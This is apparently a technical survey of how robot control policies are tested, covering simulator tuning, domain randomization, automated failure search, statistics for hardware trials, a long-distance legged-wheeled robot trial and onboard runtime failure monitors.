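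*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning a simulator of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot using only data from the robot's onboard sensors. The researchers compared the distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and policy outputs from real and simulated runs, regardless of when each value occurred. Giving both robots the same commands and comparing their positions moment by moment works badly, because small errors build up until the two are out of step, even if they walk in almost the same way.

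One of their two measures was the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For a single quantity with the same number of real and simulated readings, it is the average gap between matching entries in the two sorted lists. Suppose a real knee turns at 2, 9 and 4 radians a second in three readings, and the simulated knee at 5, 3 and 7. The sorted lists are 2, 4, 9 and 3, 5, 7, so the distance is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33. The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy, maps the readings into a space with more dimensions and compares their averages there. Both measures ignore the order of the readings, which solves the problem of drift but also means that a simulated robot that produced the right readings in the wrong order would get a perfect score.

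The team ran four command sequences on the real robot, five times each. The sequences included running at 4 metres a second and random changes of command. The team then repeated them in simulation and used an optimiser to adjust eight parameters, two for joint friction and six for the torque the knee can produce at each speed. In each of 100 rounds, the optimiser tried ten sets of values, scored them by how closely the simulation matched the real data, and drew the next ten from around the best. A policy retrained in the tuned simulator, with minor changes to its reward, ran at up to 5.2 metres a second on the real robot, compared with 3.8 before retraining and 1.6 for Spot's standard controller.

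Some of the gap remained. At high speed, the real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones, which Miller and colleagues attribute to limits in Spot's power supply. Their model did not include those limits, and adjusting its eight parameters could not add them. The improvement was in speed, which does not necessarily mean the robot would fall less often on a long patrol.

### Training with varied physics

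Domain randomization gives every simulated robot slightly different physics, in the hope that the real robot's physics will fall within the range. For the Go1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1, the mass of each body part between 80 and 130% of its nominal value, and the centre of mass by up to 2.5 centimetres. They also simulated a push every 10 to 15 seconds that changed the body's speed. The real robot then stayed on its feet through three increasingly hard kicks, which is an encouraging result from a very small test.

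A policy that has to cope with every level of friction can't make full use of a floor with good grip, which is one reason to measure physical properties where possible rather than randomize them. Miller and colleagues randomized ground friction and body mass, which change during use, but left the tuned joint friction and torque limits fixed.

Disturbances added in simulation, such as pushes, can stand in for effects the simulator does not model. Wu and colleagues applied random forces to the simulated drone for a third of a second at a time and randomly strengthened or weakened its response to commands. They then trained policies with one technique left out at a time and tested them on a real drone. With gaps tilted at 60 and 80 degrees, leaving out either technique greatly reduced the success of policies that flew by camera, but made little difference to policies given exact information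 about the gap and the drone's speed. Randomizing the length of control delays also made little difference, perhaps because the real delay was only about 20 milliseconds.

Disturbances can also prevent a policy from learning. Cha and colleagues had to leave half of their simulated humanoids undisturbed so that the policy could learn a proper gait from them.

### Random torques on a humanoid robot

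In the humanoid study, Cha and colleagues start by showing that simulation errors in mass, friction, contact and motors can all take the form of extra torques. For example, if a joint's real inertia is 20% higher than the simulated value I, then 1.2 I α = τ, where α is the acceleration and τ is the motor torque. This can be rearranged as I α = τ − 0.2 I α, so the simulator could keep the wrong inertia and still reproduce the real motion by adding a torque of −0.2 I α. Standard randomization produces only the extra torques that the simulator's equations allow. If the simulated joints are rigid, no choice of masses and frictions will make them behave like springs.

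The researchers therefore generated the extra torques with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They gave this network new random weights at the start of each episode and never trained it, so the policy encounters a different pattern of errors each time. The torques can reach 50 newton-metres. Control delay is the only physical parameter the method still randomizes.

They compared this method with standard randomization and with random force injection, which adds random torques that do not depend on the robot's state. In one test, 2,048 simulated robots walked for 20 seconds within the ranges that standard randomization had used in training. The test was then repeated with those ranges widened by 10% and further variation in ground friction. The real robot, TOCABI, is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. The last column of the table shows how it performed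 on a soft gym mat, using policies from several training runs.

| Training method | Simulated success, training ranges | Simulated success, wider ranges | Real robot on the mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% | Every policy failed |
| Random force injection | 82.3% | 77.9% | Some policies succeeded |
| State-dependent torques | 99.7% | 98.4% | Every policy succeeded |

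The torque method did best in both simulated conditions, although its policies had not trained with varied masses or frictions. Its success rate fell only slightly between the two, from 99.7 to 98.4%, but failures rose from 6 to 33. That 5.5-fold increase also matters to an operator planning for harsher conditions.

On an ordinary laboratory floor, all three methods worked about equally well on the real robot. The researchers then fitted it with feet that were 3 kilograms heavier and gripped differently, or added 3-kilogram batteries to its body. They also had it walk on the mat, which was 6 centimetres thick, and there the methods differed clearly.

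Random force injection came last in the simulated test but beat standard randomization on the mat. All three policies trained with standard randomization fell within 6 seconds. Two of the three trained with random force injection fell, at 12 and 52 seconds, while those trained with state-dependent torques kept walking for the full minute. A different simulated test, with soft, rough ground and modified feet, had ranked the methods in the same order as the mat test. Simulation can show which policy is better, but the ranking may change if the test leaves out the kind of ground the robot will walk on.

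The torque method also has limits. When the researchers added springs to the simulated joints, its policies averaged only 0.36 metres a second when commanded to reach 0.8. Policies from the other two methods nearly stopped.

### Adapting from recent observations

A frozen policy can adjust to its surroundings if it has a memory of recent readings, as the RAPTOR drone network does. The humanoid's policy compresses its recent history into 24 numbers. During training, another network has to use those numbers to reconstruct quantities available only in the simulator, such as the robot's true speed and the extra torques, so the numbers must retain information about them.

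A policy with memory may also learn the simulator's quirks. In simulation, a drone's past commands predict its motion very well, so the policy can learn to rely on them and make little use of the camera. Wu and colleagues added random forces partly to prevent this, because the policy can't predict those forces from past commands.

### Drone flights that failed at later gaps

The drone in that study is 38 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high, and it flies through a slot 60 centimetres by 20. When it is centred and tilted to match the slot, it has 5 centimetres of clearance above and below. In tests with a single physical gap, the policy succeeded in 29 of 30 flights at tilts up to 60 degrees and in 27 of 30 at steeper tilts.

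The researchers also tested tracks with several gaps close together, including one with three gaps staggered sideways. Some policies completed this track in simulation but hit the edge of the second or third gap when flying the real drone. To avoid wrecking hardware, these flights used a hardware-in-the-loop setup, in which a real drone flies in an empty room while motion-capture cameras track it and a computer generates the images it would see if the gaps were there. Poor images from the real camera therefore can't explain the failures.

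The drone's measured states after the first gap showed no significant difference from simulation. This is evidence against the explanation that small errors accumulate until the drone leaves the first gap in a position or at a speed that was rare in training. Wu and colleagues offer two other hypotheses. One is that the policy's memory diverged from its simulated counterpart even though position and speed still matched. The other is that closely spaced gaps leave less room to recover, so an imperfection that would be harmless before a single gap can cause a crash.

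The researchers have not tested either hypothesis. Engineers could test the one about memory by recording the memory, which is a list of numbers, in flight and comparing it with the memory in simulation. If that hypothesis is correct, comparing only the physical states of a real and simulated robot can miss an important part of the difference between them. Engineers could test the other hypothesis by moving the gaps further apart and checking whether the failures disappear.

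### Searching for failures automatically

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Automated search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones:

1. List what can vary, such as the payload, the floor's friction or the gust in each second, and estimate how likely each value is.
2. Run the frozen policy and score how close it came to failing, for example by its smallest distance from an obstacle.
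3. Choose new conditions close to those with the worst scores, and repeat until the computing budget runs out.
4. Run every failure again and remove the variations that made no difference, so that the cause is easier to identify.

An adversarial search looks only for the worst score. Many such searches use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the worst cases and combines or slightly changes them to produce new ones. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares a genetic algorithm with random search on a faulty controller for a surgical robot and on its repaired version, using four runs of 4,603 simulations for each combination. The genetic algorithm concentrated its tests where failures were common. Its failure rate can help compare two versions of a controller, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would fail in normal use.

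Adversarial search often finds failures that will almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way to fail. A second learner chooses the disturbances and is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for every unlikely disturbance. Suppose gusts in four successive seconds are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a drone crashes if they add up to 4. One gust of 4 and three of 0 would cause a crash, and so would four gusts of 1. The four small gusts are about 400 times as likely (e⁶, from the ratio of the probability densities), so engineers should deal with them first.

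Neither method gives the probability of failure, which is the purpose of importance sampling. Engineers draw conditions from an artificial distribution q in which failures are common, and then correct for having done so. If p is the real distribution, the estimate from N runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs x that failed.

Suppose a drone crashes whenever a single gust, again with a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 4. This happens about once in 32,000 flights, and estimating the rate to within about 10% by random simulation takes about 3.2 million runs. If engineers instead draw gusts from a distribution centred on 4, half of the runs end in a crash, and about 450 runs give the same accuracy. But if gusts below −4 also cause crashes, the sample will almost certainly include none of them, and the estimate will be half the true rate. The calculation also assumes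 that p, the original gust distribution, describes the real wind.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure, which can help an engineer decide what payload or friction to allow in the operational design domain. *EAST* (2026) describes a search that introduces faults at several points in the control system of simulated robot arms. A world model, which is a network that predicts video from the robot's actions, can replace the simulator when a scene is too hard to simulate with equations. *StressDream* (2026) steers such a model towards pessimistic predictions. The steered model sometimes predicts failure for actions that succeeded in the recorded data. These predictions could be false alarms, or the robot could have succeeded by luck.

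### Checking simulated failures on hardware

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tests whether failures found in simulation also occur on a real robot. The researchers searched in the Gazebo simulator for disturbances that made a neural network steer a small wheeled robot out of bounds, then repeated those disturbances on a physical LeoRover. Three simulated failures did not occur on the real robot, and the reported precision was 0.9508, which implies that 58 of 61 did occur.

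That makes simulation a good way to choose which tests to run on hardware, at least for this robot and this kind of failure. But precision only covers the failures that the simulator predicted, so testers also have to run the cases that succeeded in simulation on the robot to find out how many failures it misses. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a search that tests an easier-to-run stand-in alongside the target system. In a robot-arm benchmark, the search found a task on which only the target failed.

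In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers who build navigation software for industrial robots similarly said that the failures found by an automated search matched those they had seen on real robots, although one engineer would still retest on hardware. This is weaker evidence than the LeoRover trials because it relies on the engineers' memories. Turning a real incident into a simulated test was also hard work, and 37% of the engineers rated the effort as high.

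### Physics missing from the simulator

A simulated fault is valuable because engineers can reproduce it. If a policy fails under certain conditions and its replacement succeeds under the same ones, they have good evidence that the change fixed that fault. Boston Dynamics replays falls from the field in simulation for this reason. Policies trained in simulation can also transfer well to machines in places that are hard to reach, and one has controlled a satellite in orbit.

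A search cannot find a fault whose cause is missing from the simulator. A simulator with a perfect accelerometer and a perfect camera cable would never have reproduced the sensor faults of the Abu Dhabi racing drone. More simulated flights reduce the statistical uncertainty about the simulated drone, but not the difference between that drone and the real one. Engineers can add the accelerometer's limit to the simulator with very little code once they know about it, but they usually need a real flight to find out that the limit matters.

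## Hardware trials and how much reliability they can show

A trial on the real machine includes every effect that a simulator leaves out, even those nobody has thought of. But trials are slow, because someone has to put the objects back, change the battery and watch the robot. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of trials for robot arms at 10 to 60. With so few trials, luck has a large effect on the measured success rate.

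### From a count to an interval

Suppose a policy completes a task with a fixed but unknown probability, and each trial is independent of the others. If it succeeds k times in n trials, the natural estimate is p = k/n, although many other success rates could have produced the same count. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. Robotics papers often use the Wilson interval, which runs from c − h to c + h, where

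c = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

h = z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

and z = 1.96. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), for example, a robot arm assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials. The interval runs from 66.4 to 92.7%, so the arm might fail one time in three or one time in 14.

The table below gives intervals for that result and five others. The gap flights are from Wu and colleagues, and the racing drone is the one from Abu Dhabi. The mug trials are from *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of robot policies, and the humanoid trials are from *HAF-VLA* (2026).

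| Machine and task | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, gap tilted sideways by up to 60 degrees | 29 of 30 | 83–99% |
| Drone, gap tilted sideways by more than 60 degrees | 27 of 30 | 74–97% |
| Racing drone, most dependable policy | 38 of 43 | 76–95% |
| Arm, mug onto a coaster | 25 of 25 | 87–100% |
| Arm, gear assembly | 25 of 30 | 66–93% |
| Humanoid, one full task | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

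The drone's two extra failures at steeper angles could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues also tested a second policy, trained for gaps tilted forwards or backwards, and its results are better evidence that steep gaps are harder. It succeeded in all 15 flights at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 degrees and 11 of 15 at 60 degrees. There is also a physical explanation. The drone has no direct measurement of its speed and sometimes loses sight of the gap, so it misjudges its forward speed and the top of the airframe hits the gap's frame.

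The uncertainty in a measured success rate shrinks slowly with more trials. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and by about 10 points after 100.

Nguyen and colleagues report standard errors instead of intervals, and give the mug result as 100.0 ± 0.0. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero whenever every trial succeeds, whether there were 25 trials or two, so the uncertainty of a perfect record has to be calculated another way.

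### When nothing has failed

If a policy fails with probability f in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 50 clean trials, f is 5.8%, and the shortcut gives 6%. A policy that fails more often than 5.8% of the time would complete 50 trials without a failure less than once in 20 attempts. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000. One failure among the 50 raises the bound to 9.1%.

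Published bounds differ slightly depending on the statistical method. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, while the formula above gives 86.1%. The survey's limit is lower because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For 50 trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 5.7% on the failure rate, almost the same as the formula gives.

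A small number of trials will usually expose a bad policy, but it is weak evidence that a policy is reliable. A fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of not appearing in 50 trials.

The same reasoning applies to running time. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days around the clock, whereas the 43 racing flights total about 15 minutes. If the robot fails once during the test, they need about 4,700 hours in total.

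A fleet can collect operating hours in parallel, as Boston Dynamics does with its Spot test robots and delivery-drone companies do in service. Copies of a frozen policy have the same weights, so their hours can count towards one total. But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. If 3,000 robots each run for one hour, the total satisfies the formula, but the trial would miss a joint that wears out after ten hours.

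### Trials that are not independent

Trials often share conditions such as the room, operator or battery, so their results tend to agree. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested a towel-folding robot ten times from each of five starting arrangements. If some arrangements are much easier than others, ten trials from an easy one provide little more information than two or three.

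A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With five groups of ten and ρ = 0.3, 50 trials are equivalent to about 13.5 independent ones. Even if all 50 succeed, the failure rate could be as high as about 20%, compared with 5.8% if the trials were independent. If the starting arrangement completely determines the result, ρ is 1, the 50 trials are equivalent to five, and the upper bound is 45%. These figures apply to new starting arrangements, not to a factory robot that always starts from the same five.

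A drone's thrust depends on battery voltage, so flights that always begin with a fresh battery provide little evidence about reliability near the end of a long mission. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects, no matter how many times the robot picks up each one.

Training also adds variation because it starts from random weights, so the same method can produce different policies. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) therefore counts each separately generated and trained policy as one trial, and its ten successes out of ten give an interval of 72 to 100% for the success rate. This is the right way to count when judging a training method. To judge one frozen policy, an engineer has to test that policy's own weights, and test again after retraining.

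An average over different tasks can also hide poor performance on one of them. In the trials by Nguyen and colleagues, the vision-language-action model π0.5 had an average success rate of 93.6% over five tasks on a two-armed robot, with a standard error of 2 points. Its success rate was at least 96% on four of the tasks but only 72% on stacking cups.

### Comparing two policies

Finding out whether a new policy is better than the old one usually takes more trials than engineers expect. *Physical AI* puts the number needed to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% at about 356 per policy, for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same method, distinguishing 98% from 99% takes about 2,300 trials per policy, even though that improvement halves the failure rate.

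Small counts can mislead, as the Abu Dhabi drone trials show. One of the drone's fastest policies crashed in two of seven flights, while its most dependable policy failed in five of 43. If the two were equally reliable, the fast policy would still have at least two of the seven failures about a quarter of the time. The cause of both crashes, the saturated accelerometer, is stronger evidence against the fast policy than the counts are.

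Careful scheduling and blinding remove some sources of bias when comparing policies. In the hardware tests of *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator set up one starting condition and ran every policy from it in random order before moving to the next, so changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention affected all policies about equally. The operator also didn't know which policy was running, so couldn't favour one when resetting the scene or judging a doubtful result. The protocol in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) includes breaks for the operators, since tired people set up and score trials less consistently.

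Researchers also have to decide which trials count. *Rho* (2026) counts a trial as a failure if the operator stops it because of the policy's behaviour. If an unrelated camera, communication or hardware fault spoils a trial before the policy has really started, the operator repeats it. This is fair to both policies, but the resulting success rate overstates the reliability of a robot that has nobody to restart it after a camera fault.

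If experimenters check the results after every few trials and stop as soon as the new policy is clearly ahead, the false alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test rises above 5%. Each check is another chance for luck to look like an improvement. Adding trials after an inconclusive test has the same effect. Sequential tests account for repeated checking.

The test in *Beyond Binary Success* works like a series of bets. An evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and runs both policies once per round. If the new policy scores r₁ and the old one r₀, the round multiplies the stake by

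1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes before the round. With ξ = 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a round in which only the old one succeeds halves it. A tie changes nothing. The evaluator declares the new policy better once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). If the new policy is in fact no better, the stake does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every round. The guarantee still requires independent rounds under unchanged conditions.

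Snyder, Hancock and colleagues had earlier designed a sequential test for trials scored only as success or failure, which spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm over a planned maximum number of trials. On the towel-folding robot, it took 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the planned maximum, to distinguish one that succeeded in 56% of its trials from one that succeeded in 92%. When the rates were 68% and 76%, it reached no decision after 100 trials of each, which are too few for a gap of that size.

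Giving partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues reanalysed trials of two policies on five robot-arm tasks, with 50 trials of each policy on each task. Scoring each trial by the number of subtasks completed would have reduced the number of trials by about 45%. For cutting an apple, the comparison could be decided after 29 trials of each policy using these scores, but was still undecided after 50 using only success or failure.

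But a robot can often make progress on a task without reliably completing it. In 25 trials by Nguyen and colleagues, MolmoAct2, another vision-language-action model, at least nearly closed a laptop 24 times but fully closed it only seven times.

Engineers can also reduce the number of hardware trials by running the same cases in simulation and on hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that uses the paired results to correct for the simulator's errors. The method needs up to a quarter fewer hardware trials when simulated and real results agree closely, but no fewer when they are unrelated.

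### Conditions outside the sample

A confidence interval applies only to the conditions sampled in the trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested one policy for cleaning up a spill with two sets of objects. The policy succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with the white towel and short blue mug from its training data (confidence interval 67 to 89%), but in 28% of trials with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. The interval fairly summarized the trials with the training objects, but more of those trials would only have narrowed it around 80%, without revealing the lower success rate with the other objects.

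The remedy is to vary the conditions, but one laboratory can do this only to a limited extent. *RoboArena* (2025) spread its evaluations across several universities. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded which performed better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises *RoboArena* for not reporting confidence intervals or the number of trials for each policy.

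*RoboColosseum* describes a larger effort of this kind. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, factories and food courts. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI models reached over the internet. No model succeeded in more than 13% of its trials in any category of task. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people rated as easy and 0.4% on the hardest.

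Nguyen and colleagues also trained the five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded at the test site with the same robot, then tested each model 25 times per task. Some success rates were now high. π0.5 averaged 93.6% on the two-armed robot, but none of the models completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid. The blind comparisons used different tasks and starting networks, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain the whole gap between the two sets of results. Still, a buyer who sees only trials from the training site could greatly overestimate how well a model will work elsewhere.

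Operators stopped two of these evaluations for safety, one after a single trial and the other after nine. Nguyen and colleagues scored the remaining trials as failures, so one entry of 0.0 ± 0.0 represents a single attempt. For someone planning to leave a robot unattended, the safety stops are more important than the scores.

Rankings can be unstable even when policies are tested at many sites. When the researchers repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the policies on each half, the two rankings agreed on about 85% of policy pairs for two kinds of robot. For a third, a low-cost arm, they agreed on 59%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The policies ran on a laptop with a powerful GPU or on a remote server, whereas trials of a robot that works without a network would have to use the robot's own computer, which is usually slower.

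### Six runs over 2.8 kilometres

Most of these trials last seconds or minutes, but some faults take longer to appear. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) found such a fault in a 22-kilogram robot with a wheel at the end of each of its four legs. They wanted it to complete a course of about 2.8 kilometres through the Japanese city of Tsukuba, along pavements shared with pedestrians and through a park with three sets of stairs.

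In October 2025, the team drove the robot along the course by remote control, using the manufacturer's controller. The robot overheated and shut down after 36 minutes on one day and 26 minutes on the next. Trials of 20 minutes would not have revealed this problem, however many the team ran, and neither would the team's simulator, which did not model heat and ran training episodes of at most 40 seconds.

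The researchers traced the heat to the hip motors. The wheels touch the ground slightly outside the hips, so the robot's weight pushes the legs apart. The legs can't steer the wheels, and friction keeps the wheels from sliding back in, so the hip motors work harder and harder. These motors also sit inside the body, where they probably cool poorly. The team trained a new policy that lifts each foot about twice a second, which lets the leg return to its normal position. The new policy raised the total load on the motors, measured by squared torque, by about 15 to 20%, but moved much of it from the hips to joints that stay cooler.

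In December, the robot drove itself around the course six times, with all of its control and navigation software running on an onboard Jetson Orin NX. It reached the finish every time, after between 64 and 70 minutes, and never overheated. A person walked with it, confirmed that it was safe to continue at each crossing, and intervened in two runs:

| Run | Duration | Intervention or incident |
|---|---|---|
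| 1 | 1 h 5 min | None |
| 2 | 1 h 9 min | A misplaced road cone blocked the path where the team had switched off obstacle avoidance; the operator removed it |
| 3 | 1 h 10 min | A parked truck forced the robot towards the oncoming lane; the operator pressed the emergency stop because a vehicle was coming |
| 4 | 1 h 4 min | None |
| 5 | 1 h 6 min | None |
| 6 | 1 h 4 min | Its wheels became entangled with another robot's; it freed itself and continued |

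The learned walking policy caused neither intervention. The cone blocked the robot because of a deliberate navigation setting, and the robot could not detect fast vehicles. But an operator who plans to send the robot out alone has to count both interventions, and four unaided runs out of six give an interval of 30 to 90% for the rate of unaided runs. Even this range overstates how well the robot would do alone, since it also relied on a person at the crossings.

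The new policy had no shutdowns in 6.6 hours, but this is weak evidence that it solved the heat problem, because a policy that averages one shutdown every 2.2 hours could produce the same result. The temperature records are much more informative because they show how close the robot came to shutting down. No motor exceeded 68 °C in any run, at least 17 °C below the shutdown temperature, and the temperatures rose more slowly after about 40 minutes.

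Cooler weather could also have explained the improvement, because it was 25 to 27 °C during the October runs and 7 to 13 °C in December. The team therefore compared both controllers on a flat outdoor course at about 28 °C. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot reached 84 °C and shut down after 34 minutes, while with the new policy it levelled off at around 60 °C and ran for 51 minutes.

The new policy can't climb the course's stairs, so the robot switched to a different learned policy at points the team had marked on the map by hand. The robot overheats when it runs the stair policy for a long time. The December runs are good evidence of reliability on a mostly flat route with short flights of stairs, but a route with long climbs would need its own trials.

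## Monitors that detect failure on board

The Go2-W's motors heated up for about half an hour before the robot shut down, so software that compared their temperature with a limit could have warned of the shutdown. Such software is a runtime monitor, a program on the machine that tracks the policy or its surroundings and signals likely failure. When no operator can watch remotely, the robot depends on its monitors to detect problems in time to slow down, try again or switch to a simpler controller.

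### What a monitor can watch

Physical limits are the easiest thing to check. On the Abu Dhabi racing drone, one comparison per reading would have revealed the saturated accelerometer. This kind of check needs no training data and almost no computing time.

Aviation engineers used monitors with neural networks before the current work on robot arms. NASA, for example, applied runtime monitoring to a network that guides an aircraft along a runway. Simple physics can expose some errors in such a system. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres a second with its nose 2 degrees off the runway's direction drifts sideways at about 0.35 metres a second. If the network's estimate of the distance to the centreline jumps by 3 metres in a tenth of a second, the estimate is wrong, whatever the camera image looks like.

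A robot arm can put a cup on the wrong shelf without exceeding any physical limit, so some monitors check for other signs of failure. Out-of-distribution detection finds unusual inputs by comparing current sensor readings with those from training or successful runs. A monitor can also measure disagreement within the policy. Many imitation-learned policies choose actions partly at random, so the monitor can generate many candidate actions for the same image and measure how much they differ. Finally, a monitor can check progress on the task, using anything from a timer to a vision-language model that analyzes video of the robot.

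### Unusual inputs and actual failures

Unusual inputs don't reliably predict failure, because the policy may be able to handle them. Agia tested this in simulation with two robot arms that close a three-lidded box. One monitor measured how far the policy's internal summary of the scene, a list of numbers, was from the summaries recorded in 50 successful runs, relative to how much those summaries varied. The policy closed 41% of the boxes whose sizes were outside the training range, but the monitor raised an alarm in every one of these successful runs.

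With familiar box sizes, the policy failed in 9% of runs, and the same monitor missed three quarters of these failures. A scene can look ordinary even when the policy makes a bad choice or something the camera can't see is different. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe a robot that folds a rope into a pretzel. They rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The first images don't show this change, and the problem appears only after the robot puts down one end of the rope and it springs back.

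### Sentinel's consistency test

Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel, whose first part looks for erratic behaviour. It relies on the fact that many policies predict more actions than the robot executes before the next prediction, so successive predictions overlap. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the test works like this:

1. The policy predicts actions 1 to 16, and the robot executes the first eight.
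2. The policy then predicts actions 9 to 24 from a new observation. Both predictions cover actions 9 to 16.
3. The monitor draws 256 samples of each prediction and measures how far apart the two sets are over the shared actions.
4. It adds this distance to a running total and raises an alarm as soon as the total exceeds a threshold.

One of the distances is maximum mean discrepancy, which Miller and colleagues also used to tune Spot's simulator. For two sets of samples X and Y, its square is

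average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first average compares samples within X, the second compares samples within Y, and the third compares X with Y.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the similarity between the two routes is practically zero. If half the samples in each set go left and half go right, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The policy has two options but hasn't changed its plan. If all the earlier samples go left and all the later ones go right, the result is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The policy has reversed its plan, which can end in a collision.

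The test can give a misleading result when the policy settles on one of several good options. If the earlier samples are evenly split between left and right and the later ones all go left, the result is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, although nothing has gone wrong. Römer and colleagues criticise the test for this reason.

To set the threshold, Agia recorded 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real task, then took the 95th percentile of the runs' final totals. If these runs include one in which the robot closed the box but damaged its lids, the monitor will not flag similar damage later. Using human demonstrations instead of the policy's own runs caused many more false alarms, because the policy drifts into situations that the demonstrators never reached.

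The consistency test can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. In another simulated task, two arms had to cover an object with a cloth, and the policy usually failed by smoothly dropping the cloth in the wrong place. The test detected only 12% of these failures. Sentinel's second part therefore sends a video of the robot and a description of the task to a vision-language model, which predicts whether the robot will finish in time. Sentinel raises an alarm if either part does.

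### FIPER's two scores

Römer and colleagues call their monitor FIPER. It raises an alarm only if the inputs look unusual and the policy's actions are also uncertain.

FIPER measures how unusual an input is by the distance between the outputs of two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks nearly agree on similar observations but tend to differ more on unfamiliar ones, which the second wasn't trained on. Both networks work on the policy's internal summary of the images, which leaves out many details that don't affect its actions.

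For the other score, the monitor samples between 30 and 256 action sequences and divides the space around the robot's gripper into cells. For each future step, it calculates the share p of samples that fall in each cell and the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. It then adds up the entropy over all steps.

Entropy distinguishes a choice between clear options from uncertainty. If half of the samples put the gripper 10 centimetres to the left and half put it 10 centimetres to the right, the standard deviation is 10 centimetres and the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples are spread evenly over eight cells between those points, the standard deviation falls to about 6 centimetres, but the entropy rises to 3 bits. A monitor based on the standard deviation would wrongly rank the first case as more uncertain.

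FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so a single odd image or uncertain moment rarely causes an alarm. Sentinel's running total covers the whole run and therefore tends to be higher in longer runs. Römer and colleagues found that such totals detect failures largely because failed runs last longer, a difference that a timer could also detect. A running total is unsuitable for a robot that patrols without a fixed end, because the total would eventually pass any threshold.

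The table gives the main results. Both research teams applied their monitors to recorded runs.

| Monitor and test | Failures detected | Good runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency test, closing a box (simulated) | 99% | 6% | 14.7 seconds into a 24-second limit, for unfamiliar boxes |
| Consistency test, covering an object (simulated) | 12% | 7% | 7.7 seconds into a 13-second limit, for unfamiliar positions |
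| Consistency test, pushing a real chair | 80% | 10% | 9.8 seconds |
| Full Sentinel, pushing a real chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds |
| FIPER, average over five tasks | 92% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| FIPER with a stricter threshold, same tasks | 72% | 16% | 47% of the maximum run length |

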